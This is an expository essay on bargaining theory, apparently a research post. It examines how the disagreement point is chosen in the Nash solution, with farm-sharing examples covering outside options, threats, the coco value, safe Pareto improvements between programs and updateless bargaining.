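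An argument by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which Binmore and colleagues reproduce in their 1989 survey, shows that there are no other equilibria. Let M be the most that the party making the offer could get in any equilibrium, and m the least. The other party will accept anything above δM, because it can't get more by refusing, so m is at least 100 − δM. The other party can also be sure of δm by refusing, so M is at most 100 − δm. Together, these inequalities imply that m is at least 100/(1 + δ) and M is at most the same amount. Since m can't be larger than M, both equal 100/(1 + δ).

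Now suppose Ana and Ben farm separately while they argue, earning incomes that would be worth 20 to Ana and 40 to Ben if the deadlock lasted forever. A party that refuses an offer gets one round of this income and then the next agreement, so its payoff is (1 − δ) times its deadlock value plus δ times its share in that agreement. A round of delay therefore multiplies each party's gain over deadlock by δ. Applying the earlier calculation to the surplus of 40 units, whoever makes the offer gains 40/(1 + δ). As the rounds get shorter, this gain approaches 20 and the split approaches (40, 60). The disagreement point in this game is the value of permanent deadlock.

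In the breakdown game, neither party minds waiting, but after each refusal the talks end for good with a small probability p, leaving Ana with 20 and Ben with 40. Refusing an offer therefore leads to the breakdown payoff with probability p and to the next agreement with probability 1 − p. The equations are the same as before, with 1 − p in place of δ, so the split again approaches (40, 60) as p shrinks. Here the disagreement point is what the parties would have after a breakdown, and their income during the talks is irrelevant.

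The two games also use different utility functions. In the breakdown game, a party compares a certain share with a lottery, so its utility function must represent its attitude to risk, as Nash's did. In the delay game, a party compares a share now with a larger share later, so its utility function represents how willing it is to wait. The breakdown game is the closer match for parties who judge joint policies by expected utility, because their utility functions also represent attitudes to risk.

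### Why an outside option sets only a floor

An outside option works differently because nobody has to take it. Suppose again that the parties have 100 units to share and get nothing if they deadlock, but Ben can now respond to an offer by leaving for good and getting 40 units elsewhere. Without this option he would get about 50. If he threatens to leave unless Ana gives him 70, she can ignore him, because he would rather stay and get 50 than leave and get 40. The option therefore does not affect the agreement.

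If Ben can leave for 60 units, his threat to leave is credible, so Ana has to offer him 60. She doesn't have to offer more, because he has no better alternative. Binmore and colleagues state the general result that an outside option affects the outcome only if it is worth more than the party would get by continuing to bargain, in which case the party gets exactly what the option is worth.

Treating the option as Ben's disagreement utility gives very different results. With the disagreement point at (0, 40), Ben gets 40 plus half the surplus of 60, which is 70. With the disagreement point at (0, 60), he gets 80.

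| How the option enters | Ben can leave for 40 | Ben can leave for 60 |
|---|---|---|
| As a floor | Ana 50, Ben 50 | Ana 40, Ben 60 |
| As Ben's disagreement utility | Ana 30, Ben 70 | Ana 20, Ben 80 |

The floor removes the agreements that Ben would reject and leaves the disagreement point at (0, 0). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Nash solution stays the same unless the floor removes it. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would change even with the weaker option. If agreements that give Ben less than 40 are excluded, Ana can get at most 60 while Ben can still get 100, so the rule gives Ana 37.5 units and Ben 62.5.

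In the original farm example, the predicted split depends on whether Ana and Ben can go on harvesting 20 and 40 units while they negotiate. If they can, the Nash split of the pooled harvest is 40 to 60. If the land lies idle during the talks, and farming separately means giving up on a deal for good, then 20 and 40 are outside options. Both are below 50, so the predicted split is 50 to 50.

The prediction also depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, Ben can leave only after refusing an offer from Ana, so she always has a last chance to keep him. Binmore and colleagues report that Shaked found several equilibria when a party can leave after the other side refuses its offer. He had in mind fast markets where people deal by telephone and a caller can say that an offer is final. The other side believes this in only some of the equilibria.

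### What "no agreement" means for a deliberate rule

The rule examined here measures each party's gain from what that party would have had if no agreement had been made. In the table's first column, if Ana and Ben had never agreed, Ben would have left and taken his 40 units rather than stay in deadlock forever with nothing. Applied literally, the rule puts the disagreement point at (0, 40) and gives Ben 70, while the bargaining game predicts 50.

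There is a fairness argument for giving Ben 70 units. Without cooperation the parties would have had 40 units between them, and with it they have 100, so each gets half of the 60 units that cooperation produced. An arbiter who wants to divide the benefits of cooperation has good reason to count everything Ben gave up by cooperating, whether or not he could have used it as a threat. But the 1986 derivation doesn't support this argument. Ana could also reply that she would have got 50 by haggling. She has a reason to accept the rule only if real haggling is impossible, if she would lose more by haggling than the 20 units she loses under the rule, or if she doesn't yet know which of them will have the outside option.

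Sometimes the parties cannot negotiate at all. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evential cooperation in large worlds*, considers agents in distant parts of the universe who can't communicate but whose decisions are correlated because they reason in similar ways. Each might benefit the others' values in the expectation that they will do the same. He suggests the Nash solution as a compromise they could all arrive at independently. But he says it is unclear what the relevant outcome without a compromise would be, since these agents never negotiate. There are no talks that could stall, break down or be abandoned, so the disagreement point has to come from an account of what each agent would have done without the idea of cooperating.

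### How far the derivations go

Even for parties who do negotiate, the link between alternating offers and the Nash solution depends on the details. In the delay game, the more impatient party gets less. Binmore and colleagues show that as the rounds become very short, the parties' shares of the surplus are inversely related to their discount rates. If Ana discounts the future at 6 per cent a year and Ben at 2 per cent, Ana gets a quarter of the surplus and Ben gets three quarters. This is a Nash solution with unequal bargaining powers. The difference in impatience may explain those powers, but it is a poor reason for an arbiter to give Ana less, especially if she is impatient because she is poor.

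The result is more extreme if each round of delay takes a fixed amount from each party instead of a fixed proportion. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100 units, Ana goes first, and each round of delay loses her 1 unit and Ben 2. The only equilibrium gives Ana everything. If we swap the losses, she gets 1 unit. Because such a small difference can change the division so much, taking turns doesn't generally lead to a Nash split with equal powers. Another difficult case in the survey involves two equally patient people who can divide a dollar only into whole cents. If their discount factor is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. According to the survey, this usually won't matter in practice, because people distinguish amounts of money more finely than degrees of patience.

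Tyson (2004), in *Iterative Dominance and Sequential Bargaining*, objects to the turn-taking. In these games, a party has power because for one round it alone can make an offer, and the other side can refuse only by accepting a delay. Tyson doubts that real negotiations work this way. He argues that taking turns to speak may only be a convention that stops people talking at once, and that a mediator would hardly reject an improved offer because it came out of turn. When he lets the parties act simultaneously, the losses from delay settle some disputes but not others. If, at the deadline, both parties still prefer either of two agreements to no deal but disagree about which is better, his theory doesn't determine which one they reach.

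Tyson's objection weakens the case for the Nash solution as a prediction more than the case for it as a rule, because the axioms can justify the rule. The derivations still help someone adopting the rule, because they require the parties to specify when each fallback would be available and whether anyone would choose to take it.

### Should power in a fight count twice?

In *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, Esteban and Sákovics (2008) think that the standard approach makes too little use of the disagreement point. In their example, two siblings must divide an inheritance of ten euros. If they fight over it, they waste seven euros on lawyers, and the sibling with the more influential lawyer gets two euros while the other gets one. The Nash solution splits the seven euros they save by not fighting equally, so they receive 5.5 and 4.5. The difference in their lawyers' influence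 affects the disagreement point but not the division of those seven euros.

Esteban and Sákovics argue that it should. Since neither sibling would accept less than they would get from a fight, they can first agree that the stronger sibling gets at least two euros and the weaker sibling gets at least one. Seven euros remain in dispute. If they fought over those, the stronger sibling would again get two euros and the weaker sibling would get one, so they can agree on at least four and two. Repeating this brings them to 6.67 and 3.33, the same two-to-one ratio that a fight would produce.

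By the line property, a partial agreement leaves the Nash solution unchanged if it moves the siblings straight towards (5.5, 4.5), as an agreement on three and two euros would. An agreement on four and two moves them in a different direction. If we apply the Nash solution with (4, 2) as the disagreement point, they get six and four euros, whereas keeping the original disagreement point still gives them 5.5 and 4.5.

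If any disputed grain always went to Ana and Ben in the ratio one to two, the same procedure would give them 33⅓ and 66⅔ units, which is the division in proportion to their harvests alone. Esteban and Sákovics show that in simple cases like these, their solution is a Nash solution with bargaining powers proportional to the disagreement utilities. Their solution needs more information than Nash's, because the parties have to know how a fight would turn out for every smaller prize as well as for the whole.

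They present this as a theory of which agreements people will reach, whatever its moral merits, and apply moral judgement only to the parties' starting conditions. Such a theory is only a weak reason to adopt their split as a rule. The disagreement point already ensures that the stronger sibling does no worse than in a fight. An arbiter may accept that and still see no reason to reward strength again when dividing the money the siblings saved by not fighting.

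### How people respond in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested treating outside options as a floor on payoffs against the older practice of using them as disagreement payoffs. The floor's prediction performed well compared with that of the older practice.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993) ran a broader experiment, reported in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, that varied discount factors, outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first. The results mostly contradicted game theory, and the bargainers often wasted some of the available gains. Subjects who had no outside option asked for more than the theory predicts, and subjects who had one seemed to anticipate this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more where the predictions differed more. Anbarci and Feltovich estimate the response at 48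 to 88 per cent of the predicted size, depending on which demand or payoff is measured.

*How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) reports an experiment in which subjects bargained over a fixed sum against changing opponents. In each round, the experimenters randomly drew a disagreement payoff for each bargainer, between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum, and told both bargainers the two payoffs. Some subjects played a demand game, in which both bargainers name an amount at the same time and receive it only if the two demands add up to no more than the sum. Others could exchange proposals freely.

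In theory, an extra pound in a subject's own disagreement payoff should raise their agreed payoff by 50 pence, and an extra pound in the opponent's should lower it by 50 pence. Both effects were around 20 pence in the demand game and 30 pence in free bargaining, so subjects responded about 40 and 60 per cent as much as predicted. The pattern held in early and late rounds and with moderately different stakes. If Ana and Ben behaved like the subjects in free bargaining, they would settle on about 44 and 56 units, between the Nash split and equal shares.

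In the 2017 experiment, 176 subjects at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks, which matters because people might ignore fallbacks they receive by luck. They spent five minutes at a time turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence per string, and then bargained over £10. The experimenters gave some subjects shorter strings so that the fallbacks would often be unequal. Anyone who completed at least 34 strings had a fallback above £5 and would lose money by accepting an equal split. About a quarter of the pairs included someone in this position.

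When neither subject had a fallback above £5, they still responded less than predicted. The gap was largest in the demand game and smaller when subjects could bargain freely. The response was close to the theoretical one only when they could bargain freely and one of them had a fallback above £5. Anbarci and Feltovich conclude that equal division attracts people strongly as long as it leaves nobody worse off than disagreement would. In an older experiment they describe, by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer, many pairs split the money equally even though one subject in each pair could have had about 80 per cent of it without any agreement. But those subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, which may have made it embarrassing to insist on more.

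These experiments jointly test the assumptions that people follow the bargaining solution and that they care only about their own money, so they don't show that half a unit per unit is the wrong response for a rule. In 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich found that risk aversion couldn't account for the weak response, but a simple model in which people also care about what others receive could explain the main results. If that model is right, the subjects' utilities weren't equal to their payments, and an arbiter using the Nash rule would have to start from a different feasible set and a different disagreement point.

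The experiments are better evidence about whether people will accept the rule and keep to it. Subjects gave their fallbacks the least weight when these were below half the total, and Ana's fallback of 20 and Ben's of 40 are both below half the harvest. If Ana and Ben adopt the rule but then argue about each harvest, she will probably ask for 50, and he may well give her part of the increase. They can avoid this by writing down the disagreement point and the resulting split when they adopt the rule.

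## Threats and the state in which no agreement was made

So far, Ana's and Ben's fallbacks have depended only on their land. Suppose now that Ana could burn Ben's crop. This would destroy his 40 units, and she would lose 5 units because she would have to neglect her own harvest. She doesn't want to burn anything, but she could commit herself to doing it if the talks fail. If Ben believes her, the disagreement point moves from (20, 40) to (15, 0). The Nash solution then gives her ½ × (100 + 15 − 0) = 57.5 units and leaves him 42.5. Ana gets 17.5 more units than before, without burning the crop.

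Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his earlier theory to cover threats of this kind. Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017) describes his model as having two stages. Each party first declares what it will do if negotiations break down, and the two threats determine the disagreement point. The parties then agree on an efficient outcome and share the gains over that point. The threats have to be binding. Otherwise Ana would be bluffing, since if the talks failed she would rather keep her 5 units than burn Ben's crop.

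Ana's share rises with the difference between the two fallbacks, d_A − d_B, so she wants to maximize it and Ben wants to minimize it. A threat therefore increases a party's share whenever it would hurt the other party more than the party making it. Suppose Ben can flood Ana's field, which would destroy her 20 units but lose him 10. His threat lowers the difference by 10 and hers raises it by 35, regardless of what the other does, so both make their threats. The disagreement point is now (−5, −10), which would leave both with no grain and in debt, and the split is 52.5 to 47.5.

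If the parties can't transfer utility one for one, the calculation is harder, but each party still looks for the threat that gives it the best Nash solution, given the other's threat. Nash proved that with two parties there is exactly one disagreement point from which neither can improve its bargain by changing its threat.

A disagreement point set by threats can leave a party worse off than if nobody had negotiated. Treutlein gives an example in which two parties would get 3 each if both did what was best for themselves, but one can threaten an action that would leave the other with −3 and itself with 2. The Nash solution from this threat point gives 4.75 to the party making the threat and 2.5 to the other. With (3, 3) as the disagreement point, it would give each party 4.

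### The coco value

When the parties can pay each other, the result of Nash's model has a simple formula, which Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, call the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. They divide every outcome into two parts. If an outcome is worth a to Ana and b to Ben, the cooperative part gives each of them the average, (a + b)/2. The competitive part gives Ana (a − b)/2 and Ben (b − a)/2. The two parts add up to a for Ana and b for Ben.

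We find the coco value by solving the two parts separately. In the cooperative part, Ana and Ben have the same interests, so they choose the outcome with the largest total, which is worth 50 to each. In the competitive part, one party's gain is the other's loss, and the value is the most that Ana can guarantee herself whatever Ben does. If only Ana can make a threat, this value is (15 − 0)/2 = 7.5. Ben therefore transfers 7.5 of his 50 units to Ana, which gives the same split of 57.5 to 42.5.

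Kalai and Kalai show that the solutions proposed by Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten, and Kalai and Robert Rosenthal give the same result for two parties who can make payments and know the whole game. Switching to another of them therefore doesn't help Ben.

The formula can also reflect an advantage that is hard to see in the feasible set. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, one party chooses a row and the other a column. The payoffs in the top row are (2, 1) and (−1, −2), and those in the bottom row are (−2, −1) and (1, 2). The coco value is (2, 1), because the party choosing the row can always finish one unit ahead by choosing the top one. The feasible set alone would suggest an equal split of 1.5 each, since it is symmetrical, and so would the amount each party can guarantee itself, which is 0 for both.

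Kalai and Kalai address much of their discussion to an arbitrator who wants an efficient and fair outcome. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the same reasoning to any number of parties and use it to measure how much someone could extract by obstructing others. In one of their examples, a large group can produce nothing without a regulator's approval, and the regulator's position is worth 25 per cent of the output. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are together worth 42 per cent, but if approval from either one is enough, they are worth only 8.5 per cent. A regulator's position is worth only a quarter as much if the regulator expects a penalty equal to half the lost output for refusing approval without good reason.

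These are estimates of how tempting it is to demand a bribe, so they are useful for designing rules against bribery. They don't show that Ben ought to pay, and choosing a rule for sharing a harvest requires a further argument for that.

### Paying people to invent threats

Diffractor (2022) objects in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* that the coco value gives everyone a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting each other, purely to improve their position in negotiations. If Ana finds something she can do at no cost to herself that Ben would pay $1,000 to avoid, she can demand $500 for not doing it. The parties would also spend real resources on acquiring threats. Ana would give up as much as 17 units for the means to burn Ben's crop, although neither wants it burned.

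Nash also defended his threat model with axioms. According to Treutlein, one of them is that restricting a party's threats can never improve that party's result. This seems plausible because a party can ignore any option it doesn't like. The coco value relies on a similar axiom, that having more actions available never hurts a party, and Diffractor argues that this is the axiom to give up.

Diffractor's reasoning can be applied to the farms. If Ana's land is so dry that she can't farm alone without a fire spreading to Ben's crop, Ben gains a lot from pooling and might reasonably accept 42.5 units. If Ana then gains a way to prevent the fire, the axiom implies that her share can't fall, so Ben must still accept 42.5 units even though the fire would now be her choice. But Ben can consistently accept that division with a neighbour who can't help endangering him and refuse it with one who can.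 The same applies in the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car has no steering wheel will get the road to himself, but if someone fits one, the other driver can demand that he sometimes swerve.

Diffractor proposes a disagreement point at which each party's fallback is its best response to the other's, known in game theory as a Nash equilibrium. Ana then cannot count a fire that she would regret starting. A Nash equilibrium is a different idea from the Nash bargaining solution, and it can be very inefficient.

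### What would have happened without an agreement

The rule examined here uses a never-agreed baseline, as opposed to a leave-now baseline, which is what a party would get by quitting an agreement already in force. But "if no agreement had ever been made" can itself mean several things:

- The parties never met, and neither affected the other.
- They met, and each did what was best for itself, given what the other was doing.
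- They tried to agree and failed, and whatever would really have followed did follow.

Another example helps compare these readings. Instead of burning Ben's crop, Ana could steal 20 units from him at night and lose 5 of them on the way home. This would leave her with 35 units and him with 20. Unlike burning, stealing would make her better off even if Ben never negotiated with her.

| Baseline | Ana can burn Ben's crop | Ana can steal Ben's grain |
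|---|---|---|
| Never met | (20, 40); split 40 to 60 | (20, 40); split 40 to 60 |
| Each does what is best for itself | (20, 40); split 40 to 60 | (35, 20); split 57.5 to 42.5 |
| What would really have followed | (20, 40) if she was bluffing, (15, 0) if she wasn't | (35, 20); split 57.5 to 42.5 |
| Nash's chosen threats | (15, 0); split 57.5 to 42.5 | (35, 20); split 57.5 to 42.5 |

Only the never-met baseline removes the reward in both cases. The equilibrium baseline removes the reward for harm that Ana would inflict only to influence the bargain, but it still rewards harm that is profitable in itself. If the baseline is what would really have happened without an agreement, the result depends on Ana's character. She gets 17.5 more units if she is vindictive enough to start the fire, which gives her a reason to become vindictive or to hire someone who is.

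The philosopher David Gauthier used a baseline close to the never-met one in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He thought a bargain should start from a position free of the effects of coercion. His condition, adapted from John Locke, forbids people to better their own position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been in their absence. He made an exception for people who can't otherwise avoid becoming worse off themselves. This condition excludes both the fire and the theft, so the disagreement point is (20, 40) in both columns. Gauthier used a different bargaining solution from Nash's, but for Ana and Ben it also gives 40 to 60.

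Gauthier's main reason for this baseline was that people may not keep an agreement whose terms depend on coercion. In one of his illustrations, masters who are tired of paying for whips and guards free their slaves and expect them to go on serving voluntarily, but the former slaves have no reason to continue once the coercion has stopped. If Ana's 57.5 units depend on her ability to burn Ben's crop, she has to maintain that ability, and Ben has a reason to build a firebreak. Neither has this kind of expense under an agreement at 40 to 60.

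The never-met baseline is harder to apply when people affect each other in many ways. Ben may have learned to farm from Ana's father, or his well may be low because her family dug one nearby. Someone has to decide which of these influences to remove. The equilibrium baseline may therefore be easier to use when every harmful option would leave the party carrying it out worse off. The never-met baseline is safer when some of those options would benefit the party carrying them out.

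### A party with a real threat may refuse

Ana has a good reason to accept 40 units even though she could get 57.5 by threatening Ben, because she gets 57.5 only if he gives in. If he refuses to negotiate under threat, she gets 20 units by farming alone, or 15 if she also burns his crop.

Harm that benefits the person who causes it is a more serious problem. Suppose Ana can steal 30 units from Ben and get 25 of them home, so that without an agreement she would have 45 and he would have 10. Under the never-met baseline she would get 40 units, so she does better by stealing. Using (45, 10) as the disagreement point would give her 67.5 units, far more than she needs to stop stealing.

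A better approach is to treat theft as a floor, like the outside options discussed earlier. The disagreement point stays at (20, 40), but the parties exclude any agreement that gives Ana less than 45 units. The Nash solution is then 45 to 55. Ben still gets less because Ana can steal, but he doesn't also give her half of what they save by preventing the theft. Whether he should give up even this much depends on whether he can lock his barn or call a magistrate, either of which would reduce what Ana can get by stealing.

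### There may be several equilibria

The equilibrium baseline doesn't always give a single disagreement point. Suppose that when Ana and Ben farm separately, they both need the only threshing barn in the same week. Whoever gives way loses 10 units to damp, and if neither gives way, each loses 15. Ana giving way is one equilibrium, which leaves them with (10, 40), and Ben giving way is another, which leaves them with (20, 30). Ana's share of the pooled harvest would be 35 units under the first disagreement point and 45 under the second, so they will disagree about which to use.

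Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which a shared random signal assigns each party an action and neither gains by deviating if the other complies. Ana and Ben could toss a coin for the barn, which gives them (15, 35) on average and leads to the 40 to 60 split again. Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium, which is mathematically convenient, and they are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria. But there are usually many of them, and Diffractor admits to having no principled way to choose one. The coin toss looks fair here because Ana and Ben have the same amount at stake, but the stakes won't always be equal.

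In a footnote to *Endogenous bargaining power*, Esteban and Sákovics mention another possibility, setting each party's disagreement utility to the lowest it gets in any of the equilibria. For the barn, this gives a disagreement point of (10, 30), and the split is again 40 to 60. With this method, nobody has to argue about which equilibrium would have occurred, but a party that could do very badly in some unlikely equilibrium will get a worse deal.

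Having more than two parties adds a further difficulty. Diffractor's method of dividing the gains requires knowing what each group could earn without the others, which depends on whether the others would cooperate among themselves or fight. Diffractor calls the proposal "a fairly dissatisfying solution" and presents the problem as open.

### Nobody sees the conflict that an agreement prevents

One comment on Diffractor's post suggests setting the disagreement point at whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down, since the parties can then be sure that the agreement improves on it. The comment notes that people who reach agreement never find out what would have happened otherwise, so it suggests assuming that bargaining sometimes fails and using the observed results of those failures.

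Ana and Ben could look at neighbouring farms that failed to reach an agreement. But those farmers may have failed because they were unusually hostile, in which case their losses exaggerate what Ana and Ben would have suffered. Alternatively, Ana and Ben could farm separately in one randomly chosen year out of fifty. Together they would lose 40 units in each such year, or an average of 0.8 units a year, which is a small loss for good information. But both would know that the result affects their future shares, so in the year apart Ana would have a reason to burn Ben's crop to show what she is like without an agreement.

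The other baselines also require guesses about events that never happened, but some are easier than others. Ana's and Ben's harvests before they pooled their land are good evidence of what they would have had if they had never met, but don't show how angry the two would have been after a failed negotiation.

### Would an updateless agent carry out the threat?

Diffractor's case against extreme threats is that the party making them would not want to carry them out. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, replied that this reasoning is updateful, because it depends on what Ana would prefer once the talks have failed. An updateless Ana would instead consider the policy "burn the crop if the talks fail" as a whole. If Ben would give in to this policy, she gains 17.5 units in the situation that actually occurs and would lose 5 units only if the talks failed, which doesn't happen.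 She would therefore adopt the policy and intend to carry it out. Demski makes the same reply about chicken, where an updateless driver can choose to drive straight.

This is a good reply to the claim that such threats are never credible. But Ben can also be updateless and adopt the policy of never accepting less than he would have received if Ana had been unable to threaten him. If Ana expects this, her threat gains her nothing, and she does better by accepting 40 units.

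The results of these policies are:

| | Ben gives in to threats | Ben refuses threats |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana threatens** | (57.5, 42.5) | (15, 0) |
| **Ana doesn't threaten** | (40, 60) | (40, 60) |

This table has two equilibria. In one, Ana threatens and Ben gives in, and in the other, Ben refuses threats and Ana doesn't make any. Being updateless doesn't determine which one they will end up in. If each commits to the policy that would be best if the other responded to it, Ben's crop burns.

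Treutlein thinks it reasonable for rational agents to refuse to give in to coercion, and so not to use a threat that the other party has committed to as the baseline for measuring their gains. He also notes, following Stuart Armstrong, that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome is the default. "Give me 17.5 units and your crop will be safe" is extortion if the default is that Ana leaves the crop alone. It is fair trade if the default is that lightning will set the crop on fire, and Ana is offering to put the fire out. Ben therefore needs a baseline before he can apply his policy of refusing threats, so he can't use that policy to choose the baseline.

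This gives the parties a reason to write the baseline into the rule before either has prepared a threat. If both expect threats not to affect the outcome, Ana has no reason to make one, and Ben loses nothing by his policy of ignoring them. This is also the better equilibrium if there is any chance that talks will fail by accident, because nobody has promised to burn anything. Demski also observes that, with an equilibrium baseline, a party can gain by changing its preferences before bargaining. The never-met baseline has the same problem. He doesn't consider this a very strong argument, because the whole scheme already fails to reward honest reporting.

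### When there are no negotiations to fail

Treutlein's agents in distant parts of the universe can't threaten each other, because they can't communicate. He considers it plausible that their disagreement point is the equilibrium in which each agent pursues only its own values. If each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from all the others, as he assumes, there is essentially only one such equilibrium, so the problem of the threshing barn doesn't arise.

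He also considers Nash's threat point. These agents have no talks in which to make threats, so he thinks threats should matter even less to them than to ordinary negotiators. But he doesn't dismiss threats entirely, because if bargaining theory is relevant to agents who never bargain, threats might be too.

His main argument against the equilibrium baseline involves groups of three or more. In one example, three agents would get 5, 5 and 15 if each pursued only its own values. The first two can get 8 each by cooperating with each other, but this leaves the third with at most 5, because it had been benefiting from their separate projects. An agreement that satisfied everyone would have to give the pair 8 each and the third agent its original 15, and no joint policy can do this. If the three use the equilibrium as their baseline, the pair does better by making an agreement without the third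 agent.

Treutlein suggests assuming instead that the other agents may form any efficient compromise among themselves, but won't harm anyone just to make a threat. Each agent's baseline is the best it can do in the worst of these cases. In the example, this reduces the third agent's baseline from 15 to 5 and leaves the other two at 5. He offers this as a way to get agreements that no subgroup wants to leave, but it doesn't always work. In another of his examples, his formula and the equilibrium both give each agent a baseline of 3. The Nash solution from there gives two of the agents 4.33 each, although they could get 5 each by leaving the third out. This problem doesn't affect Ana and Ben, since neither has anyone else to make a deal with.

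### When the parties use different baselines

If Ana measures her gains from (15, 0) and Ben measures his from (20, 40), she will demand 57.5 units and he will demand 60, but they have only 100 units to share. If both have committed to these demands, they will fail to agree, even though each is applying the Nash solution correctly.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study how parties can limit the damage in such cases without first agreeing on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way the parties bargain that is certain to leave nobody worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could avoid the destruction of a war by holding a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning the territory as the war would.

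However, there are usually many possible improvements, and the parties may disagree about which to use. One country might insist on a lottery with the same odds as the war, and the other on a fair coin toss. This disagreement looks like the original bargaining problem again.

DiGiovanni and colleagues show that part of the problem can still be solved. They assume that each party submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. In their example, two assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting happens and both employers get 0.

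Each program starts with its usual demand. If these demands conflict, each program produces a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they return to their original demands. An assistant that insists on the first slot can therefore add the third slot to its set as a last resort.

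Adding the third slot doesn't weaken the assistant's position. That slot is worth 1 to the other employer, who could get at least that much by accepting the first slot, so the other assistant has no new reason to hold out. If the first assistant offered something more generous, such as a coin toss between the first two slots, the other assistant might refuse the first slot in the hope of getting the coin toss.

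The main theorem generalises this. A party can always extend its program, without expecting to lose by it, so that if both parties do so, each gets at least its worst payoff among all the efficient outcomes. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1 for each employer. The theorem shows only that parties don't expect to lose by extending their programs, so the guarantee also requires the assumption that a party will extend its program whenever it doesn't expect to lose by it. Under these assumptions, no higher payoff can be guaranteed.

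*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, lists other conditions. The parties must commit independently, each must be certain that the other's commitment is genuine, and both must know the whole game. Each must also believe that the other won't bargain harder in response to the extension. The paper focuses on advanced AI systems because they might be able to check each other's code, whereas two farmers would find these conditions much harder to meet.

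Even if Ana and Ben met the conditions, the guarantee could be worth very little. Giving the whole harvest to either of them is efficient, so the worst efficient payoff for each is 0, and they already expect more than this from farming separately. The guarantee would help if both had made threats and the disagreement point were (−5, −10), since it would rule out an outcome that is worse for each of them than giving up the whole harvest.

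Ana and Ben could guarantee themselves much more by agreeing in advance to consider only splits between the two they are demanding. Ana would then get between 40 and 57.5 units and Ben between 42.5 and 60, so even their minimum shares would be better than farming alone. In the worst case, their disagreement over the baseline would waste 17.5 units, compared with the 40 they would lose by farming separately or the 85 they would lose if Ana carried out her threat.

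## Judging non-agreement before the information arrives

Ana and Ben might agree to measure their gains from what each would have had if they had never met, but still disagree about how much that is. If Ana's 20 units are an average over wet and dry years, once it has rained she would like to count her fallback as 40, while Ben would like to keep it at 20.

Under the updateless rule, the rain makes no difference. The parties choose the joint policy π that maximises

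∏_i (E[u_i | π] − E[u_i | no agreement]), with no gain negative.

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of all the parties' gains. Both expected values use the prior. The parties solve this problem once, before they observe anything, and then carry out π.

Under the updateful rule, they solve a new bargaining problem after each observation o. The policy for what to do next then maximises

∏_i (E[u_i | π, o] − E[u_i | no agreement, o]).

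Economists often study bargains that take place after some information has arrived. In Al-Najjar and Gary-Bobo's *Bargaining over Treatment Choice under Disagreement*, experts see a public dataset, revise their beliefs, and then choose a treatment by the Nash solution. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) uses an intermediate case, in which each party knows its own fallback when bargaining starts but has only probabilities for the other's. The paper describes this timing as standard. *Geometric UDT* comes closest to stating the updateless rule directly, although its bargainers are hypotheses within one agent's prior and their fallback is the updateful policy.

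### A wet spring or a dry one

Suppose Ana's land does well only after a wet spring and Ben's only after a dry one, and wet and dry springs are equally likely. Farming alone, the one whose land does well would harvest 40 units of grain and the other would harvest nothing. Their pooled land yields 100 units after either kind of spring. Now let each party's utility be the square root of the grain it gets, so that both dislike risk. Ana, for example, is indifferent between 25 units for certain and an even chance of 100 units or nothing.

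If they bargain after a wet spring, Ana's fallback utility is √40 = 6.32 and Ben's is 0. If Ana gets *a* units, the product of gains is (√*a* − 6.32) × √(100 − *a*), which is largest when *a* is 77.9, so Ben gets 22.1. After a dry spring the shares are reversed, so before the spring each party expects a utility of ½ × 8.83 + ½ × 4.70 = 6.76.

If they bargain before the spring, each has an expected fallback utility of ½ × 6.32 + ½ × 0 = 3.16. Using the utility of the average harvest, √20, instead would give too high a figure. The two parties are now in identical positions, so the Nash solution splits the harvest 50–50 whatever the weather, which gives each a utility of 7.07.

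Both parties do better by bargaining early, because an early bargain also insures them. At shares of 77.9 and 22.1, moving one unit of grain from the lucky party to the unlucky one lowers the lucky party's utility by about 0.06 and raises the unlucky party's by about 0.11. Before the spring, each would agree to give up some grain if lucky in exchange for more if unlucky, but after the spring it is too late for this exchange. If utility were equal to grain, late bargaining would give shares of 70 and 30, which average 50, and neither party would gain from bargaining early.

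The lucky party's fallback also affects whether anyone wants to keep the bargain:

| Lucky party's harvest alone | Arrangement | Lucky party's share | Unlucky party's share | Each party's expected utility before the spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No agreement | 40 | 0 | 3.16 |
| 40 | Bargain afterwards | 77.9 | 22.1 | 6.76 |
| 40 | Bargain beforehand | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 60 | No agreement | 60 | 0 | 3.87 |
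| 60 | Bargain afterwards | 85.9 | 14.1 | 6.51 |
| 60 | Bargain beforehand | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |

With a fallback of 40, the lucky party would like to reopen the negotiations but would still rather take 50 units than farm alone. With a fallback of 60, the early agreement requires the lucky party to accept 50 units even though leaving would give 60. The advantage of bargaining early also grows, from 0.31 to 0.56, so the agreement is more valuable in the case where the lucky party will want to break it.

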